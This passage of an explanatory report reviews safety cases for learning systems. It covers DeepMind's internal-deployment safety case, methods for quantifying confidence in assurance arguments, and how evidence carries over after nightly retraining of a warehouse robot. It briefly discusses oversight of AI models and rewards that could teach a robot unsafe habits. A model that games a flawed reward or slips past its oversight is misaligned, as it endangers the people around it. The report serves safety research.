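The reviewers could not tell exactly what system the argument covered. The "AI model" might have been the language model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" might have meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" either. It had listed several defeaters of its own argument, and the reviewers praised its openness. But it did not estimate the risk these defeaters left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

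One premise was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled the support for it "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. As a rebuttal, they cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 without anyone needing to hide anything.

The reviewers also asked how long the argument would remain valid. DeepMind had extended it to the model's "immediate successors" within four months, without measurable criteria. Barrett and colleagues want developers to state *validity boundaries*, the model versions, settings and levels of capability beyond which the argument no longer holds. They also want *re-evaluation triggers*, events, such as a model update, after which someone must reassess the argument. If the warehouse set its boundary by version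 number, its argument would expire every morning. It would need a different boundary, such as limits on the robot's speed, and would have to show that each new version stays within it.

This is a single review, and reviewers who look for faults usually find some. The reviewers applied the standard for a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one or had published it as research. Bloomfield also helped create Assurance 2.0, the method they used to judge the case. Some of the faults they list, such as departures from the rules of CAE, may therefore matter less to people who use another method, but an argument that doesn't identify its system is defective by almost any standard.

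It is less clear how much the structured method contributed. The reviewers' combined notes from the first reading already contained many of the problems they later developed. They had studied the method the week before, so it may have prompted them. But much of the benefit may have come from having several people read separately, which a warehouse could arrange cheaply.

The whole exercise took about four person-months, which is too slow for a robot that retrains every night and is a reason to automate the search. In 2024, Usman Gohar and colleagues tried language models on assurance cases for two systems. The models proposed some defeaters that experts had already recorded and some plausible new ones. Matching the experts' list shows that a model can find known defeaters, but nobody has a list of the unknown ones, so the match doesn't show how many of those the model misses. If a model also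 proposes fifty defeaters every night and forty-five are worthless, the engineers will soon stop reading them.

### Doubts that nobody can list yet

Engineers know most of the ways a brake can fail from long experience with brake failures. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that traditional safety cases depend on such knowledge and that it isn't available for modern AI systems. Developers discover what a large model can do after training it. An outside supplier may also change the model without telling the system's owner.

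The warehouse robot is simpler than the systems they have in mind, and its designers can list quite a lot before release.

| Doubt | Can they list it before release? | Does retraining reopen it? |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes may wear | Yes | No |
| The log may miss light contact | Yes | No |
| The reward may ignore close passes | Yes, if they know that rewards go wrong in this way | No, but the effects may grow |
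| The robot may take a corner too fast | Yes, though not why it would | Yes |
| The robot may learn to rely on people jumping aside | Perhaps only after someone has seen it | Yes |

Experience with other systems lengthens the list. Composer's invalid tool calls, for example, are a reason to ask the robot's designers about aborted deliveries.

It also helps to list the ways the robot could harm people instead of the habits it might learn, because nobody can list every habit that a year of retraining might produce. The robot can only strike someone by moving into them or by failing to stop, and engineers can list the speeds, loads and distances at which that would cause injury. They can then raise the doubt about a corner without guessing why the robot would take it too fast. This works because the robot can do so little. For a system that writes software or answers any question, the list of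 possible harms is open-ended, and DeepMind's reviewers had to draw up their own list.

Even a good list of doubts does not stay resolved when the system keeps learning. Suppose engineers have resolved twelve doubts about a delivery robot, five about the brakes, sensors and building, and seven about how the robot chooses its speed and route. One night's retraining reopens the seven but not the five, and the robot starts its first delivery in the morning.

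## Putting a probability on the conclusion

The warehouse manager has to decide whether to let the robot make that first delivery. A diagram can show her which seven doubts are unresolved, but not whether the chance of harm is small enough to accept.

She could ask the engineer for an opinion in words, but people interpret the same words differently. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion, who disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. Numbers can also mislead. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were seriously worried about how the O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that made the risk look much too small.

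A number has one clear advantage, which is that the manager can combine it with the harm she would face if the argument were wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby take a formula for this from guidance on nuclear power plants:

overall risk = *P* × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it is wrong),

where *P* is her confidence in the argument. Suppose the argument concludes that the robot will strike someone once a year, and she is 99% confident in it. If it is wrong, she thinks the rate could be 1 in 1,000 deliveries, or 73 collisions a year. She should then expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 73 = 1.72 collisions a year. Her 1% of doubt contributes over two-fifths of that total, so she might do better to spend money on checking the argument than on making the robot slightly safer.

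### Aptness

Mesmer and colleagues assign the probability to the warrant. They call a warrant *apt* if it is a relevant model for drawing conclusions in the case at hand, and they define its *aptness* as the probability that it is apt.

One example is the warrant "all birds fly", which takes an engineer from "Ernie is a bird" to "Ernie can fly". If she knows only that Ernie is a bird, she has to estimate how likely the rule is to hold for Ernie. She might think of penguins, decide that Ernie is unlikely to be one in North America, and answer 0.8. She also has to allow for exceptions she hasn't thought of. The SERC report's list of exceptions ranges from kiwis to a wooden carving of a bird.

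A warrant can fail to be apt while its conclusion is true, so the engineer needs two more probabilities, one for the conclusion if the warrant is apt and one for the conclusion if it isn't. If *a* is the aptness, then

P(conclusion) = *a* × P(conclusion if apt) + (1 − *a*) × P(conclusion if not apt).

Whether one warrant is apt may depend on whether another is. Jay objected to the analogy between Earth and Mars, so the engineer has to judge the analogy under four combinations of conditions, based on whether the rover succeeds on Earth and whether Jay's opinion is apt. To assess Jay's opinion, Mesmer and colleagues put the chance that he is reliable at 0.9 and that his expertise fits the topic at 0.7.

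Suppose the engineer's warrant is that last month's delivery logs are a guide to how the robot will behave tonight. She would be 99% sure the robot meets its safety target if the logs are relevant, and 60% sure if they are not. If the warrant's aptness is 0.9, she is 95% sure overall, and if it is 0.5, about 80% sure. As retraining makes the logs less relevant, her overall confidence moves towards 60%, the number with the least evidence behind it. A number of this kind also causes the problem in SERC's calculation for a vacuum-cleaning robot's wheel.

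### A test worth $28,800

For the vacuum-cleaner firm, the six-spoke wheel is certain to withstand its loads and costs $100,000 over the production run. The three-spoke wheel costs $40,000 but might break. Mesmer and colleagues value wheels that hold at $100,000, so the six-spoke design has a utility of zero, and the three-spoke design has an expected utility of

$100,000 × p(hold) − $40,000.

The cheap wheel is the better choice when p(hold) is above 0.4.

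A simulation has cast doubt on the cheap wheel, but Joe, an expert, has questioned the simulation, perhaps because it doesn't represent the surfaces in a home. The engineer puts the probability that Joe's opinion is apt at 0.8. From this and her other judgements, Mesmer and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.28 that the simulation is apt.

One of the printed inputs must be wrong. According to the text, the simulation has a 0.4 chance of being apt if Joe's opinion is apt and a 0.6 chance if it isn't, which gives 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. The later results all use 0.28, which would require the 0.4 to be 0.2. This looks like a slip in the text, and it doesn't affect the choice of wheel.

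If the simulation is apt, the engineer gives the wheels a 0.4 chance of holding. If it isn't, she gives them 0.1. So

p(hold) = 0.28 × 0.4 + 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.184,

and the expected utility of the cheap wheel is −$21,600. Without more evidence, the firm should buy the expensive one.

The firm could also test the cheap wheel's fracture strength. The engineer thinks that this test would be apt with probability 0.9. If it is, she puts the chance that the wheels hold at 0.8 when the simulation is not apt and at 0.6 when it is. If the test is not apt, she goes back to 0.184. The new total is

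0.9 × (0.28 × 0.6 + 0.72 × 0.8) + 0.1 × 0.184 = 0.688.

This raises the expected utility of the cheap wheel to $28,800 before subtracting the cost of the test. Mesmer and colleagues conclude that the firm should run the test if it costs no more than that.

### What the test is really worth

But the engineer has only planned the test, so it provides no evidence yet about the wheel's strength.

Before the result is in, her present belief must equal the average of her possible later beliefs, each weighted by how likely she is to reach it:

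p(hold) = P(pass) × p(hold given a pass) + P(fail) × p(hold given a fail).

If she expected her probability to average 0.688 after the test, she would have no reason to set it at 0.184 now. Mesmer and colleagues go from one number to the other by assuming that the test will probably favour the wheel. They also leave out that the firm can choose a different wheel depending on the result, which is what makes a test valuable.

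The following recalculation is new here and does not come from the SERC report. It keeps the prior of 0.184 and assumes that the test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the wheel is strong or weak. The chance of a pass is then

0.184 × 0.9 + 0.816 × 0.1 = 0.247,

and the chance that the wheels hold, given a pass, is 0.1656 / 0.2472 = 0.67.

| Result | Chance of the result | Chance that the wheels hold | Better design | Expected utility |
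|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.247 | 0.67 | Three spokes | about $27,000 |
| Fail | 0.753 | 0.02 | Six spokes | $0 |

The two later beliefs average to 0.184, as they should. The firm gains $27,000 about a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so the test is worth about $6,700. Even a perfect test would be worth only 0.184 × $60,000, or about $11,000. A firm that paid $28,800 for the test would be paying more than four times its value.

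Mesmer and colleagues would probably reply that the 0.1 was never a considered belief. They call it "plausible in the absence of any data", so it may be a placeholder. An engineer who knew about aluminium wheels might start much higher, and judging by the 0.8 and 0.6, she seems to expect this wheel to hold.

If the engineer really believes before the test that the cheap wheel has a 0.688 probability of holding, it is already the better choice and is worth $28,800 to the firm without any test. The test adds value only because it might catch a weak wheel, which is worth about $7,100 by the same method as before. No test could be worth $28,800, whatever she believed beforehand, because even a perfect test is worth at most 0.4 × $60,000 = $24,000. It reaches that value when p(hold) = 0.4 and she is undecided between the designs.

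The defence explains the number but doesn't make the result valid. Standard decision analysis gives sensible answers when the beliefs are consistent. But if an engineer uses a placeholder for her belief before the test and a considered judgement for her belief after it, she will mistake the difference between them for the value of the test.

### Twelve ways to measure confidence

Others had tried to calculate confidence in arguments before SERC. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of quantities whose probabilities depend on one another. SERC's method is closely related to these. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which distinguish disbelief in a claim from uncertainty about it. The last used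 weighted averages.

Most of the papers supported their technique with an example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the example where they could, then changed it to see whether the answer stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was a poor basis for variations.

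In six techniques, good evidence for some claims could hide bad or missing evidence for others. One counterexample is an argument that engineers have dealt with 21 hazards. When all the evidence is good, the technique scores the sufficiency of the safety claim at 0.80. When the evidence for one hazard becomes almost worthless, the score falls only to 0.77, and the technique still accepts the argument. A manager who read only the score would have no reason to investigate that hazard.

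Another fault, which Graydon and Holloway found in three techniques, is that the score depends on how finely the hazards are divided. When they merged nineteen of the well-supported hazards in the same argument into one, the score dropped from 0.77 to 0.08, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed. Someone could therefore raise the score by dividing the well-supported hazards more finely.

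Other counterexamples each apply to a single technique. Zhao and colleagues built a Bayesian network on Toulmin's layout, so their technique is the closest of the twelve to SERC's. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. Another technique rates a hazard log partly by whether there is information on the competence of the staff. A log produced by two engineers with a long record of incompetence could be rated highly, because that record counts as information on their competence.

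Graydon and Holloway advise readers to try extreme inputs on any new proposal, and the wheel example fails such a check. By this report's own calculation, again not taken from a source, the wheels have a 0.28 chance of holding if Joe's opinion is certainly not apt, but only a 0.16 chance if it certainly is. So the more the engineer trusts Joe, who dismisses an unfavourable simulation, the less she expects the wheels to hold. This happens because the placeholder, again the cause of the problem, is 0.1, which is lower than the 0.4 she would believe if the simulation's bad news were relevant.

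Two of the techniques had some direct evidence, but it was weak. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged sample arguments, and their judgements differed from the technique's results about as much as from their own earlier judgements. However, the researchers had used the same students' answers to set the technique's parameters. In a survey about the other technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments, but they had only seen a presentation about it.

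Graydon and Holloway also found that few of the papers explained how to use the result. If a calculation gives 80% confidence, a manager still needs to know whether that is enough. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide which critical systems to use until there is strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy. Such evidence could be that different analysts get similar results from the same argument, or that systems with low scores have more accidents. They do not claim that the underlying probability theories are wrong.

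Mesmer and colleagues cite the study in their review of related work but do not address its criticisms. Like most of the papers in the study, theirs has one worked example.

### Probability after logic

Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this criticism and give probability a smaller role in Assurance 2.0. Engineers must establish that the argument is logically sound and resolve every serious defeater before they estimate confidence. They can then use the estimate to compare arguments, find weak spots, or decide how much evidence a less critical system needs. Slides from NCC Group (2024) describe the purpose of the estimate as exploring trade-offs, "not deliver verdict". In their revised report, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) still rank logic and the search for defeaters above probability.

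This order addresses the counterexample with 21 hazards. If the evidence for one hazard were worthless, nobody should have accepted the claim about it, so the engineers would never reach the calculation. That is a fair answer, but it depends on reviewers noticing the bad claim without relying on the calculated probability. Following this order also means the warehouse manager gets no probability this morning, because the seven doubts are unresolved.

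Bloomfield and Rushby used to calculate confidence in the main claim by multiplying the confidence in all the subclaims, or by adding up the doubts. They no longer recommend either method for general use, because both always give very low confidence in the main claim of a large argument. They now choose the calculation according to how the subclaims support the main claim. The table shows the results of several of their calculations for three subclaims with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

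| How the subclaims support the main claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their doubts may not overlap at all | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each covers a separate, equal part of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
| Each addresses the same doubts, some more fully than others | Highest confidence | 0.90 |
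| Each addresses the whole claim in an independent way | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The same three numbers can give a final probability anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how the engineer thinks the subclaims relate. That judgement therefore matters more than small differences in her confidence in each subclaim, and a manager who sees only the final percentage can't tell which judgement she made.

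Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply by the confidence in the step's side-claim. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated analysis gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. But if the engineer is only 90% sure of the side-claim of independence, confidence falls to just under 90%.

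This result is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so an engineer who did the extra work would end up less confident. Bloomfield and Rushby take it to mean that the second method adds little. The multiplication assigns zero confidence to the case where the methods are not independent, although she would still have her test results. If she is 95% confident in that case, her overall confidence is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%. The lower number is a safe minimum, but it underestimates her confidence. SERC's wheel has a similar problem, because both calculations depend on how confident the engineer should be when a warrant fails. Mesmer and colleagues use 0.1, and Bloomfield and Rushby in effect use zero.

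Their most convincing example uses a Bayesian network to explore a weakness. It models a program, its specification, and the *oracle*, which is whatever decides if a test result is correct. With the numbers they assume, the engineer starts about 98.5% sure that the program is correct. A passed test raises this to 99.5% and a failed test lowers it to 59%. Weighted by the probability of each result, these average to the starting belief, which was not the case in the wheel example. In the model, an incorrect program would pass a third of the time, largely because the oracle is poor. If the engineer first insists on a specification that is easy to test, that chance falls to 13%.

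Bloomfield and Rushby say they plucked these probabilities "from the air". That matters less here than it did for the wheel, because they use the model to learn what to improve, not to set a price. An engineer can repeat the calculation with other numbers. If the oracle remains the weak point, she can work on improving it without knowing the exact probabilities. This benefit is plausible but untested. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that few participants in studies of assurance-case users have been very enthusiastic about quantitative methods.

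### Measuring the aircraft instead of the argument

All these methods estimate how far to trust an argument, and there is no way to check the estimate afterwards. Neither one accident nor a year without accidents would show whether 90% confidence in a safety argument was right. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) avoids this difficulty by estimating the probability that the system itself has a particular property at a particular moment, which it calls an *assurance measure*.

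The system is an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway. A camera on its wing sends images to a neural network with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far off its heading is, and an ordinary controller steers accordingly. The claim is that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline. The true distance is uncertain because the network's estimates can be wrong.

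Asaadi and colleagues estimate the true distance with a *dynamic Bayesian network*, a model in which the probabilities at one moment depend on those at the moment before. They divide the width of the runway into nine intervals. At each step, the model assigns a probability to each interval, using:

- its estimate of where the aircraft was at the previous step;
- the neural network's previous estimates of distance and heading, since the controller steered by them;
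- the current camera image;
- a check on whether that image is unlike the ones used in training.

If the image is unusual, the model gives it less weight. The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities of the seven intervals, out of nine, that lie within the 2-metre limit. In one simulated run it was about 95%. The model also predicts six steps ahead, or about two seconds. Asaadi and colleagues based this on the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the limit.

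Unlike most of the methods that Graydon and Holloway examined, this one has a decision rule. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the claim no longer holds. The system turns the measure into a command to stop, slow down or continue. The threshold came partly from engineering judgement, as a compromise between the risk of leaving the runway and the risk of stopping too often. A 30% threshold would be far too lenient for a warehouse robot near a person, but an aircraft that drifts more than 2 metres from the centreline still has some runway left.

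Asaadi and colleagues tested the model in a flight simulator, which records the aircraft's true position. They compared the model with the neural network's own estimates, which are another way to decide whether the aircraft is inside the limit. The table gives results for three of the test conditions. The first network had trained on afternoon images in clear and overcast weather, and the second on images in clear weather only.

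| Neural network and test condition | Violations noticed by the neural network | Violations noticed by the model | Safe positions that the model accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, clear at 7:30 am | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Second network, overcast at 12:15 pm | 1% | 99% | 80% |
| Second network, clear at 11:45 am | 20% | 80% | 98% |

Under the overcast sky, the neural network missed nearly every violation, while the model detected nearly all of them. But the model also rejected a fifth of the safe positions, and in the last condition it still missed one violation in five.

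This is better evidence than any of the twelve techniques had, because the researchers compared the results with the truth. But they checked only whether the model fell on the right side of the 30% threshold. They did not check whether the aircraft was inside the limit in 95% of the moments when the model gave a probability of 95%. A manager would need that second check to use the percentage in a risk calculation, and it would be easy to do with a simulator.

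The measure also covers only what Asaadi and colleagues chose to model. They treat obstacles as a separate property, so an aircraft could be exactly on the centreline, with an assurance measure near 100%, and hit a parked vehicle. Someone therefore still has to argue that the measured properties together amount to safe taxiing. Asaadi and colleagues intend their measures to be one part of an assurance case, alongside its written argument.

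The warehouse could build something similar to continuously estimate the probability that the robot is too close to a person. It would need reliable records of where the robot and the people actually were. A simulator produces these automatically, but in a real building they would have to be measured. The warehouse could then test the estimates against thousands of ordinary encounters, but few would include the rare situation that leads to a collision.

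The warehouse robot retrains every night, but the taxiing system's neural network was trained before use and did not change during the tests. Asaadi and colleagues fitted their model to about 37,000 images, together with the network's estimates and the aircraft's true positions. If the network had retrained overnight, it might have made different mistakes the next day, and the model would still have been based on the old ones. The warehouse would therefore have to refit its model to each new version of the robot, using data that version had not yet produced.

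## What old evidence shows after the system has changed

Until a new version has produced its own data, the only evidence at the warehouse is about earlier versions. Only part of that evidence is still valid, because some of it describes software that no longer runs.

### One night later

The test results have to be considered separately. The measured stopping distances still hold within the tested limits. The software that detects people has not changed, but it may have to work in untested lighting if the new version uses a different aisle more often. A simulated run of the old speed-and-route component is still an accurate record of that component, but it does not by itself show how the replacement behaves.

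Even a small update to a learned component can invalidate a proof about it. Suppose an engineer has proved that a fixed piece of code never passes the motors a speed above 2 metres per second, and that yesterday's learned component always slows down near people. The first proof still holds after retraining, because retraining cannot alter the code, but the second does not apply to today's component, however similar its parameters. She has to redo the second proof after each update, or prove in advance that no permitted update can break the property.

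The warehouse can still use the field record to estimate how often people step out from behind the shelving, at least until their habits change, but not to determine how tonight's version of the system will respond to them.

The *process audit* seems to stay valid the longest, but it doesn't show that a new version is safe. If an auditor confirmed last month that the maker checks its data and archives every version, the maker presumably did the same for last night's update. That update used new data, though, and following the procedure faithfully can still produce a dangerous version.

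So evidence about the parts that learning cannot alter mostly carries over. Evidence about the learned part carries over only with an extra premise:

*The new version is no worse than the old one in the respect that matters.*

The last five words are important, because a version can be better on most deliveries and worse at one blind corner.

Some standards do not allow this premise. According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. Under that rule, the robot's delivery record would be worthless every morning. Salako and his co-authors think this could reasonably be called too harsh. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record should count for something,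 though it is difficult to work out how much.

### The cost of doubting the improvement

In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) offer a calculation for cases such as a nuclear plant replacing its emergency-shutdown system with one that everybody thinks is better. Their measure is the probability that the system fails on a single demand. For the robot, a demand is a delivery and a failure is a strike.

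They assume that every test has the same chance of failure, that tests are independent, and that the tests resemble real use. In one of their examples, the assessor then commits herself to only two beliefs:

- She is 99% sure that the old system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000.
- She is 90% sure that the new system is no worse than the old one.

Many sets of prior beliefs fit these two statements. Littlewood and colleagues search all of them for the one that gives the new system the highest expected failure probability, a method they call *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor doesn't have to invent opinions, and the result is no more optimistic than her stated beliefs justify.

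Before any tests of the new system, the worst case is easy to work out. Her two beliefs are both true with a probability of at least 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89, and the new system's failure probability is then at most 0.001. In the remaining 11%, nothing she has said rules out a system that fails every time. The expected value is therefore

0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.111.

The table shows how this changes as the new system passes tests without a failure. The middle entry in the first column of results is calculated from the paper's formula, and the other entries come directly from the paper.

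| Confidence that the new system is no worse | Untested | 10 clean tests | 1,000 clean tests | 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.111 | 0.0051 | 0.00104 | 0.001 |
| 99% | 0.021 | 0.0017 | 0.00101 | 0.001 |
| 100% | 0.011 | 0.0014 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Passing a few tests helps a great deal, because a system that always fails cannot pass even one. But the estimated probability of failure then never falls below 0.001. The assessor said only that the old system was probably *no worse* than 1 in 1,000 and that the new one was probably *no worse* than that. A cautious reader can take both statements to mean "exactly as bad as", and no number of clean tests can rule that out.

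For the robot, the same formula gives a worst case of about 0.0012 after 200 clean deliveries, so by evening the warehouse has recovered nearly all the confidence it had in the previous version. But the robot made those deliveries among people, starting from a worst case of one strike in nine. That night it retrains, and the warehouse again has an untested version.

Doubts also add up from night to night. If the warehouse is 99% sure each night that the new version is no worse than the last, and the nights are independent, then after thirty nights it is only 74% sure that no update made the system worse.

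To get the worst case below 0.001, the assessor has to state a further belief about the old system. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that it can never fail, the worst case falls to 0.00036 after 1,000 clean tests and 0.000037 after 10,000. That belief may be reasonable for a simple program that shuts down a reactor, but it would be absurd for a robot that drives among people.

She could instead give a full probability distribution for the old system's failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues found that updating this distribution with the new system's tests gives a result that is too optimistic, even if she is certain that the new system is no worse. For one distribution in the paper, with an average failure probability of about 0.001, this method gives 0.00008 after 10,000 failure-free tests, while the true worst case is 0.00014. After 100,000 such tests, the worst case is about three times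 the method's answer.

A small improvement can make a bad system harder to detect. If the new system is as bad as the old one, the tests will probably expose it, but if it is slightly better, it may be just good enough to pass and still bad enough to matter.

Evidence from the old system may save testing only for someone who has almost no doubt that the change was an improvement. With 90% confidence in the improvement, Littlewood and colleagues need 100,000 failure-free runs to claim a failure probability of 0.000114. A standard calculation that ignores the old system needs about 40,000 to claim the same figure with 99% confidence. With complete confidence in the improvement, 100,000 runs support a claim of 0.0000263, for which the standard calculation needs 175,000. The comparison is rough because one method gives an expected value and the other a confidence limit.

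Littlewood and colleagues stress that they chose the numbers in their examples arbitrarily. They also knew of no case in which anyone had quantified "no worse".

### Reasons to believe that a change is harmless

Salako and colleagues ask what could justify such a number and give six examples, three in which the system changes and three in which its surroundings do.

| Reason to expect the same or better | Doubt that remains |
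|---|---|
| Better methods produced the new system | It may be an unusually poor product of a good process |
| Engineers removed known defects | The repair may have introduced a new defect |
| Engineers added an independent safety monitor | Extra safety equipment occasionally causes failures |
| The tests had more than their share of situations that strain the hardware | The testers may have picked the wrong situations |
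| The tests had more than their share of situations where software faults tend to lie | This tendency holds only on average |
| A proven product moves to a milder setting | The setting may be harsher in some way nobody noticed |

Littlewood and colleagues mention a famous failure of the last kind. Engineers reused a navigation unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, believing the new rocket would place no greater demands on it. The unit had not changed, but the demands on it were greater.

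None of the six reasons applies to a robot that retrains overnight. The same procedure produces every version, so later versions aren't the product of better methods. Adding a monitor to version 15 gives a reason to think that it is no worse with the monitor than without it, but not that version 16 is no worse than version 15.

Retraining most closely resembles the removal of known defects, since the robot trains partly on yesterday's near misses. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that programmers who set out to fix a fault succeed more often than they make matters worse, so 50% confidence in a repair would be cautious. With the same assumptions about the old system, that gives a worst case of 0.51 for an untested version, or about one strike every two deliveries. Even 50% may be too high for retraining, because a programmer repairing a fault is trying to reduce failures, while retraining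 increases a reward that may not reflect safety.

The 2021 paper also shows that a larger old record does not always help. Its main example is a driverless car that has driven safely in one city and is about to move to another. The company is 90% sure that the car meets a very strict safety target, and wants to be 95% sure that it meets a target a hundred times less strict, roughly the death rate of human drivers. Without any record from the first city, the car would need to drive 75.5 million miles without a death.

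If the company is also 95% sure that the second city is no harder, a record of about 10 million to 1 billion miles in the first city generally reduces the new miles required. A much shorter record leaves the requirement above 75.5 million. Oddly, a much longer one does too, and the requirement grows without limit as the old record does.

This happens because the company has not ruled out the possibility that a car that is superb in the first city falls just short of adequate in the second. The better the car proves to be in the first city, the more weight this possibility gets. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such a belief, and they agree that experience would not normally support it. But believing that the car is "probably no worse" in the second city does not exclude it. Anyone who wants to use a long record needs a stronger claim about how the old and new performance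 are connected.

For the warehouse, the training procedure connects the old evidence to the changed system. A percentage confidence that the changed system is "no worse" is a poor substitute for explaining what that procedure can and cannot change.

### Which parts of the safety case to redo

Engineers at the University of York ask how much of the work behind a safety case has to be repeated after retraining.

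*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) starts from AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a learned component's safety case alongside the component itself. Each of AMLAS's six stages produces evidence and a template for the argument that uses it. The paper cites earlier studies that applied AMLAS to a satellite system for detecting wildfires and to software that advises doctors on treating sepsis.

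The table applies the six stages to the warehouse robot, which Picardi and colleagues do not discuss.

| AMLAS stage | A question it would settle for the robot | After a night's retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Which hazards can the speed-and-route component cause? | The answer stands |
| Requirements | How slowly must it drive near people? | The answer stands |
| Data management | Do the training data cover the people and aisles it will meet? | Redo for the new day's data |
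| Model learning | Does the training method suit the task, and did it run properly? | The method stands; check the new run |
| Verification | Does the trained component meet its requirements? | Redo |
| Deployment | Does it work safely inside the whole robot? | Mostly stands, unless it now drives in ways the other parts were not designed for |

Picardi and colleagues write that, under current practice, a retrained model must go through all six stages again and needs a new safety case. They propose *transfer assurance*, in which the effort is proportional to the change. The name comes from transfer learning, a technique in which developers keep most of a trained neural network fixed and retrain only some of its layers.

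The process begins before release, when engineers search the safety case for assumptions that could stop being true and build a monitor for each. If the case for a speech recogniser states that the training data were adult voices, the monitor should detect a child's voice. Often nobody can check directly whether the model's output was right, so the monitor needs indirect evidence. For example, a 30 mph sign is unlikely on a British motorway, so if a car's camera reports one while its position data place it on a motorway, the reading is probably wrong.

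When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to improve the model, people assess the effect on the safety case. They may decide to leave the model alone and restrict where the system operates. If they retrain it, they plan the retraining and the safety case renewal together, so that a limited change to the model needs only limited new evidence. They then repeat the affected parts of AMLAS and update the monitors.

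This is sensible for a maker that releases a new version every few months. It helps the warehouse much less, because verification, the hard part, has to be redone every night. Freezing most of a network doesn't necessarily help either. The frozen layers still compute what they did before, but the retrained layers may use the result differently, which could change the robot's behavior in ways that hurt people.

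Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they present a concept without an experiment and consider only retraining done offline in batches. They say they do not yet have a strategy for partial assurance of models that learn incrementally. Their impact assessment also depends on human judgement, so a robot that retrains nightly would need an expert available every night.

### A safety case that changes with the evidence

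In a *dynamic assurance case*, data from operation keeps the argument up to date. Denney, Pai and Habli described the idea in their 2015 paper *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, though Picardi and colleagues note that the paper did not cover how to apply it to learned components.

Abeywickrama and colleagues, whose tool redraws GSN diagrams when verification results change, describe in some detail how the updating could work. The claim that *the robot can stop in time for anyone who steps out at the corner of aisle 4* might rest on brake tests and a simulation of the corner.

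1. **Link the claim to its assumptions.** Engineers record that the robot takes the corner at no more than 1 metre per second, that the detector sees a person at least 2 metres away, and that the floor is dry. They write these in a form that a program can read, along with an estimate of what it would cost to renew the evidence.
2. **Monitor the assumptions.** A program compares each one with live data. It can also track a confidence score for the claim, with a minimum such as 0.95.
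3. **Reopen the claim when an assumption fails.** On Wednesday, the new version takes the corner at 1.2 metres per second. The program marks the claim as unsupported. Every claim that depends on it loses support too, including the main claim that the robot strikes no one.
4. **Sort the evidence.** Engineers label each item valid, invalid or uncertain. The brake tests are still valid if they covered 1.2 metres per second. The simulation is invalid, because it used the old speed.
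5. **Gather new evidence.** They start with what matters most for safety and what costs least. A program can repeat some checks by itself, while others need a person.
6. **Restore or withdraw the claim.** If the robot can stop in time at 1.2 metres per second, they restore the claim with the new limit. If it can't, they withdraw it, and the warehouse has to slow the robot down or close the corner.

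Writing the assumptions down is useful even without the software. In an ordinary safety case, the assumed speed at the corner might appear only in the settings of a simulation that nobody has opened recently.

But the robot keeps driving during steps 3 to 6, so it also needs something that can take control at once. The monitor in this example detects the higher speed only after the robot has taken the corner at that speed. The maker could catch some changes earlier by running each new version through recorded situations before its first delivery.

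Assuming a speed limit works better here than assuming a version number, which would reopen the claim every night until the engineers learned to restore it without checking. But a speed limit would miss any dangerous change that does not affect speed, such as cutting the corner too closely.

### ENTRUST and planned changes

The most complete worked example of a dynamic assurance case is for a system that adapts without learning. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method for software that changes its own settings when conditions change. Engineers build part of the assurance case before release, and the software fills in the rest each time it chooses a new configuration.

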